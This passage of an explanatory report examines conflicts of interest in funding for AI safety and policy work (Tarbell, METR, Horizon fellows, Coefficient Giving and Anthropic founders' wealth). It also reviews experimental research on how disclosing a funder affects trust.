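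Tarbell's defence, as Dossier summarises it, is editorial independence. Donors are not involved in the journalism, outside judges score the applications, and Tarbell's staff neither see nor shape a story before publication. Each funded article ends with a line saying Tarbell supported it. Dossier replies that staff make the final decision when the judges disagree, and that choosing which reporters to pay is already a form of editorial power. That criticism is fair, and much the same as the one about how Horizon selects its fellows.

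Dossier also complains that readers can't tell when a story exists because Moskovitz's foundation thought it worth paying for. The disclosure line only partly addresses this, because it names Tarbell but not Coefficient Giving, just as a Senate form names only Horizon.

The argument that Tarbell serves Anthropic's interests is harder to sustain. Dossier complains that Tarbell steers applicants towards stories about dangerous AI and "corporate villainy". Such stories could easily embarrass Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable models. Frightening coverage might lead to rules that favour big companies, as critics of licensing argued in 2023, but it might equally lead to rules that slow Anthropic down, which Moskovitz says he wants. Dossier also calls Moskovitz a major shareholder in Anthropic, although he had given the shares away by the time Open Philanthropy changed its name.

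### Disclosure, recusal, divestment and new donors

| Remedy | An example | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | METR's note about its staff's social ties | The ties themselves |
| Recusal | METR's policy of reducing conflicts where it can | Conflicts that cover the whole job |
| Divestment | Coefficient Giving's promise of future equity to the malaria charity | Marriages, friendships and board seats |
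| More donors | Coefficient Giving's search for money beyond Good Ventures | Dependence on AI wealth, if the new donors have it too |

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it lets outsiders check the others. Moskovitz and Tuna have given up ownership of their Anthropic shares, but while the recipient is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the gift also separated the shares from their AI grantmaking. Disclosure isn't enough on its own, though. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove, but a careful reader who learns of a conflict must still decide how far to trust the report.

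Recusal works best when a conflict affects a small part of someone's work. A METR researcher with close friends at Anthropic could test Google's models instead. Muehlhauser could hardly have done the same in 2023, because his job was AI policy and almost any policy on advanced AI might affect Anthropic. Senate fellows whose funders care about AI have the same difficulty. In such cases, recusal would do little unless the person left one of the two posts.

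Divestment is the best remedy for conflicts of interest that come from owning shares. It is permanent, and outsiders can verify it if they know where the shares went. The malaria commitment is well designed because the recipient is named, does no AI policy work and gets the equity immediately. But divestment would not have resolved the conflict-of-interest concern about Karnofsky's marriage.

AI safety groups may become more dependent on a single source of money even as they gain donors, because so much of the new money will come from Anthropic. Semafor calls Coefficient Giving "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new wealth. If Anthropic's co-founders paid out 10% of their $112 billion pledge each year, the $11.2 billion would be more than five times what Coefficient Giving expects to give to all causes in 2026. Alexander Berger has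 said that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he doesn't expect Coefficient Giving to play an overwhelmingly dominant role. Even if he is right, groups that examine Anthropic could end up relying on its founders and staff for funding.

The sums would also rise and fall with the companies being examined. TNW pointed out that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for auditing AI just as the case for auditing it grew stronger. The field went through something similar with FTX, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* found that Coefficient Giving and other likely recipients were well aware of that precedent.

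Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so evaluators have a few months to decide what they will accept. The statement by METR's head covers payments from AI companies but not gifts from their employees. That distinction will be hard to maintain because, as Pollard reports, Anthropic matches employees' gifts of equity with company stock. An evaluator that accepted such a gift directly could end up owning Anthropic shares, which Anthropic's own standard forbids.

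Government money would avoid this, although Berger notes that the American and British AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff. If all the leading companies paid into a pooled fund run by somebody else, no single company could cut off its own evaluator. Some effective altruists have suggested a smaller step that funders could take now: giving sensitive grantees longer grants with independent protection against non-renewal. An evaluator that published a damning report on Anthropic would then have time to find other donors.

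## Does naming a funder raise or lower trust?

In most experiments, people trust advice or research less once they learn that someone behind it has a stake in the conclusion. Whether funders should disclose also depends on other effects. Disclosure gives outsiders records they can check, which can do some good even if trust falls. It can also change how the person disclosing behaves, sometimes making their advice worse even when trust is unaffected.

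Most of this research is about doctors, paid advisers and political advertisements, and none of these experiments tested a grant for AI policy. The loss of trust is probably the finding that best applies to such grants, because it appears among doctors, economists and the general public. The findings on advisers apply less well, since they depend on personal rewards that congressional fellows don't get.

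### Advisers who exaggerate

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University either guess how much money was in a jar or advise a guesser. Advisers could examine each jar closely, while guessers saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the guess was too high, and about half of their guessers got a note saying so. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages for six jars that held $18.16 on average:

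| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested figures $3.32 above their private estimates, and advisers with a disclosed one suggested figures $7.10 above theirs. Guessers who read the note discounted the advice by about $2.50 more than those who hadn't, but the advice had gone up by $4. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing.

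The students tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice could push a guess closer to the truth by accident. The average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were so scattered that the errors were larger. A follow-up with 261 people used Pittsburgh house prices, which participants estimated more accurately. The four houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,137, and advisers who had to handwrite a disclosure suggested $255,394.

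Horizon fellows don't get a bonus when a senator backs export controls, so they have much less reason to exaggerate than these students had. Moral licensing could still affect think tank staff who list their donors online and then feel they have dealt with the problem.

Think tanks also have reputations to protect, unlike the anonymous students. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They still concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

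Some laboratory studies find that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that it works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. That is a problem for readers of a think tank's AI paper, because its authors probably believe what they wrote. Jason Matheny, for example, was already suggesting rules for AI before RAND's 2023 gifts. A reader who learns about the gifts knows there may be a bias, but has no good way to tell how much to correct for it.

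### Listeners who find it hard to refuse

Disclosure can also make people follow advice they distrust. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), members of the public chose between two small lotteries, one with clearly better prizes. An adviser with a conflict of interest got a prize only if the chooser picked the worse lottery. The table shows the share of choosers who picked the worse lottery.

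| Experiment | People | No disclosure | Adviser disclosed | Organisers disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small prizes | 240 | 42% | 76% | |
| Larger prizes | 124 | 30% | 75% | |
| Adviser or organisers disclose | 144 | | 75% | 53% |
| Adviser knows, or doesn't know, that the organisers disclosed | 252 | | 77% | 60% if the adviser knew, 43% if not |
| Choice made in private | 278, with the row below | 12% | 42% | |
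| Choice made in front of the adviser, then reconsidered in private | | 21% | 71% at first, 41% after reconsidering | |

In the first experiment, disclosure lowered trust from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale among choosers whose adviser recommended the worse lottery, so they weren't rewarding honesty. They also felt more uncomfortable saying no, because both sides now knew that the adviser would miss out on a prize if they refused. The researchers compare going along with the advice to giving money to a beggar you would rather have avoided.

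When the organisers disclosed the conflict instead, choosers felt less pressure and trusted the advice about as much. This is a modest argument for a public register of fellows' funding, like the one Travis Moore proposed, or for press coverage. With either, a Senate office could learn who pays a fellow without the fellow having to raise it.

In Congress the pressure is probably weak anyway, because fellows are junior to the people they advise and get the same stipend whatever a senator decides. *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), a later study by the same researchers, found across four experiments that disclosing a financial or nonfinancial conflict could make people worry that rejecting the advice would signal distrust of the adviser. This fits an office better, since an aide who works beside a fellow every day might let a doubtful point pass to avoid seeming distrustful.

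Disclosure can also raise trust. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and find the blogger more persuasive. The effect was weaker when readers stopped to think about the disclosure. A grant from a well-known foundation might impress people in the same way, but the effect might fade once someone explains the foundation's interest in the subject.

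### Doctors and industry-funded trials

In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested whether doctors judge a drug trial by its quality or by who paid for it. They invented three drugs and wrote 27 research summaries describing trials of high, medium or low quality. Each summary either named a drug company as the funder, named the government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or didn't mention funding. Science-Based Medicine, a medical blog that quotes the paper at length, reports that 53% of the 503 doctors in the sample responded, and The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* puts the number of respondents at 269.

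Doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when they read that a company had funded the trial than when the summary didn't mention funding. The odds ratio was 0.68, so if half the doctors would otherwise have prescribed the drug, about 40% would do so after reading the disclosure. They were also less likely to call the trial highly rigorous (odds ratio 0.63) or to have confidence in its results (0.71). Doctors were half as willing to prescribe a drug from a company-funded trial as one from an NIH-funded trial.

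Kesselheim told Medical Xpress in *Can disclosure hurt the translation of research?* (2012) that doctors marked down good and bad company-funded trials by similar amounts. The researchers feared that doctors would ignore sound research. The Incidental Economist replied that some discount could be rational, because a doctor can't tell from a summary whether the company withheld data or left an unfavourable trial unpublished.

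Evidence on actual bias suggests that doctors should discount weak industry-funded studies more than strong ones. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) pooled medical reviews from 1998 to 2023 and found that industry-sponsored studies were about 1.4 times as likely to report significant results in the sponsor's favour. The gap was very large among observational studies and much smaller among randomised trials. A think tank's proposal for licensing AI has no randomised trial behind it and depends heavily on judgement, so readers have more reason to discount it for its funding than doctors have to discount a well-run drug trial.

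Kesselheim's result may overstate the effect of naming a funder, because the company-funded summaries also disclosed that the lead author had financial ties to the company. Other studies of doctors found little or no effect. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* found that disclosing industry funding didn't change how reliable or relevant Dutch psychiatrists considered a trial. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a three-arm trial with general practitioners, found no evidence of a large effect on their confidence in the conclusions.

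### Amounts, terms and political views

The main survey in Barrios and colleagues' 2025 paper comes closer to policy research. They showed economists and about 1,500 members of the American public nine findings, mostly from economics, and asked how much they believed each one. Respondents then read about a conflict of interest, which the researchers varied at random, and said how it changed their view. Trust fell by 28% on average. It fell by about a third among the public, according to Chicago Booth, and by less among economists.

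The size of a payment affected trust less than its existence did. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee reduced it by 44%. Levine and Zwetsloot may therefore have gained little by withholding figures from Bordelon. Readers already knew that Open Philanthropy had paid for the fellowship, and disclosing a large amount would probably have reduced their trust only slightly more.

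The terms mattered much more. When a company supplied private data and kept the right to review the paper, trust fell by 52%, but when it gave up that right, trust rose by 12%. If readers judge grants the same way, a grantee would gain more trust by publishing a promise that the funder can't review its work than by publishing the grant amount. Open Philanthropy's old grant pages sometimes listed terms like this, such as Matheny's discretion over the gifts to RAND.

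Political conflicts reduced trust by 17% on average, compared with 27% for financial conflicts. The political result is relevant to Open Philanthropy because critics object to its views on AI as well as its donors' investments. But Democratic and Republican readers differed greatly in how they reacted to authors from the other party. Because Moskovitz has donated to Democrats, naming him could lower a Republican office's trust much more than a Democratic one's.

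These percentages probably overstate the effect on real decisions, because asking people how a conflict changes their trust tends to prompt them to lower it. Barrios and colleagues cite another study in which disclosing an author's conflict made a medical paper only 7% to 16.5% less likely to enter a digest for family doctors. They suspect the true effect is larger, because colleagues may not want to punish powerful authors.

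Other researchers' failure to disclose conflicts may also lower trust in honest researchers. Only 2% of the economists surveyed thought that academic economists disclose their conflicts properly. Readers who suspect hidden conflicts everywhere will also distrust papers with no disclosure, even when the researchers have nothing to disclose. After allowing for this background suspicion, Barrios and colleagues estimate that a paper with a conflict is worth 39% less to readers than the same paper without one.

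### Attack ads and their donors

Dowling and Wichowsky (2013), in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, varied what people learned about the interests behind a political attack ad from an unfamiliar group. Disclosing the donors made the ad less effective, but admitting that they were secret hurt it more, according to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013).

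A larger follow-up did not find the same penalty for secrecy. In *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016) showed a professionally made ad against a fictional state senator to 2,020 people recruited online. The senator kept more support when the ad named four top donors, who had given between $1.1 million and $3 million each, than when it stated that the group "does not disclose the identity of its donors". But neither version differed significantly from an ad with no disclaimer. The ad worked well in every version, and only 16% of viewers still preferred the senator.

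The researchers thought the line about undisclosed donors might have been too subtle for most viewers. A newspaper report that a spokesman won't say how much his organisation spent is much less subtle, so the 2013 result may be the better guide to what happened to Open Philanthropy.

Disclaimers that named only the group had almost no effect. In the 2016 study, the standard disclaimer, "Paid for by USA Forward", had no significant effect on the senator's ratings or vote compared with no disclaimer. Lesenyie tested differences between state disclosure laws in randomised experiments and also found that a disclaimer with only a veiled group's name made no difference in most cases. Readers probably learn about as little from the name "Horizon Institute for Public Service" on a Senate form, or from the line at the end of an article disclosing Tarbell's support.

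### Tobacco money through a foundation

A British survey, *The UK public's trust in tobacco industry involvement in science*, tested how trust changes when a company's money passes through a foundation. In 2017 the cigarette company Philip Morris International launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, initially pledging $1 billion over 12 years. The researchers recruited 1,580 British adults and analysed answers from the 1,337 who had an opinion on every question. Each person read about either the company, the foundation or an independent charity, Cancer Research UK. The description of the foundation omitted its source of funding.

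The charity got an average trust score of 5.79, the foundation 5.04 and the company 4.66. The researchers then told the foundation's group who had paid for it. People still thought its scientists were competent, but had less trust in the scientists' good intentions, in the findings and in how the foundation would use them. Going by the published test statistics, each of these fell by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, a fairly small drop. People who were more conservative changed their minds less.

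These results support David Skaggs's objection to paying fellows through Horizon, because participants trusted the foundation's name more than the company's. They don't show how much trust Horizon would lose if everyone knew about Moskovitz and Tuna. The tobacco industry spent decades misleading people about smoking, and few donors have a reputation that bad. Open Philanthropy also published its link to the fellowship, although someone who saw only Horizon's name would have been in much the same position as the British participants before they learned about the tobacco money.

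### Records that outsiders can check

Disclosure can be useful even if ordinary readers ignore it, because researchers can compare the records with other data. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, used seven drug companies' public records to build a database of their payments to doctors. In *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies* (2012), Norris, Holmer and colleagues used the database to check whether highly paid doctors had disclosed the payments in their publications.

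*Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications* compared payments with prescriptions by 667,278 American doctors. Those who had received any industry payment were more likely to prescribe expensive drugs of uncertain benefit. This correlation doesn't prove that the payments changed what doctors prescribed, since companies may choose to pay doctors who already like their products. It is similarly uncertain whether Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND changed RAND's views or were made because RAND already shared the funder's views.

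Critics have used Open Philanthropy's grants in a similar way, but they have much less data to compare the grants with. Researchers can count prescriptions, but Congress keeps no public record of which fellow drafted which clause.

Public records may also discourage donors. *Disclosing disclosure* (2014) describes a planned experiment on whether people would give less if they knew their donation would appear online with their address and employer. It never took place because candidates for Congress in 2012 were afraid to tell their donors this. Their fear doesn't show that donors would have given less. But Cain also argues that people will go to some trouble to avoid the conditions that trigger a disclosure rule. A rule that covered Good Ventures but not donor-advised funds would give donors who want privacy an obvious way to avoid it.

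### Disclosure before and after an accusation

Open Philanthropy had published the cost of the first fellowships before Politico's article, but Levine wouldn't give later figures. Advocates of think tank reform usually recommend disclosing funding before others report it. The Quincy Institute's *Restoring Trust in the Think Tank Sector* argues that publishing funding pre-empts criticism, and that the long-term benefits far outweigh any short-term bad publicity. After a dispute over Google's funding of the think tank New America, LSE's *How funder pressures can torpedo the credibility of research* (2017) warned that one perceived failure to disclose can badly damage a think tank's credibility. Both give sensible advice, but neither tests whether early disclosure works.

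Polls don't settle the question either, because people can want to know who funds a think tank and then trust it less when they find out. Transparify's *Citizens Demand Think Tank Transparency, Too* describes a survey of more than 2,000 Americans in which only a fifth trusted think tanks and 56% didn't know whether to trust them. Responsible Statecraft (2022) reported another poll as a clear signal that the public expects think tanks to disclose their donors.

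There is little experimental evidence on how the timing of disclosure affects trust. Cain cites research in which managers who volunteered bad news about future earnings seemed more credible, at least in the short term. In the lottery experiments, choosers trusted an adviser who disclosed a conflict about as much as one whose conflict the organisers disclosed. But those advisers had no choice about disclosing, and the organisers' note wasn't an accusation, so this is only weak evidence that disclosing first doesn't increase trust. In the British survey, nobody was told about the foundation's tobacco funding from the start, so some of the lost trust could have come from finding out late rather than from dislike of tobacco money.

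A direct test for AI policy would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give congressional aides the same memo on chip exports, with Good Ventures named at the top of some copies and no funder named on the others. Some of the aides with unmarked copies would then read a news article revealing who paid for the memo, and half of those aides would get a version adding that the funder had refused to say how much. The difference in trust between aides who saw the name on the memo and those who read the article without the refusal would measure how much trust a funder gains by being named up front.
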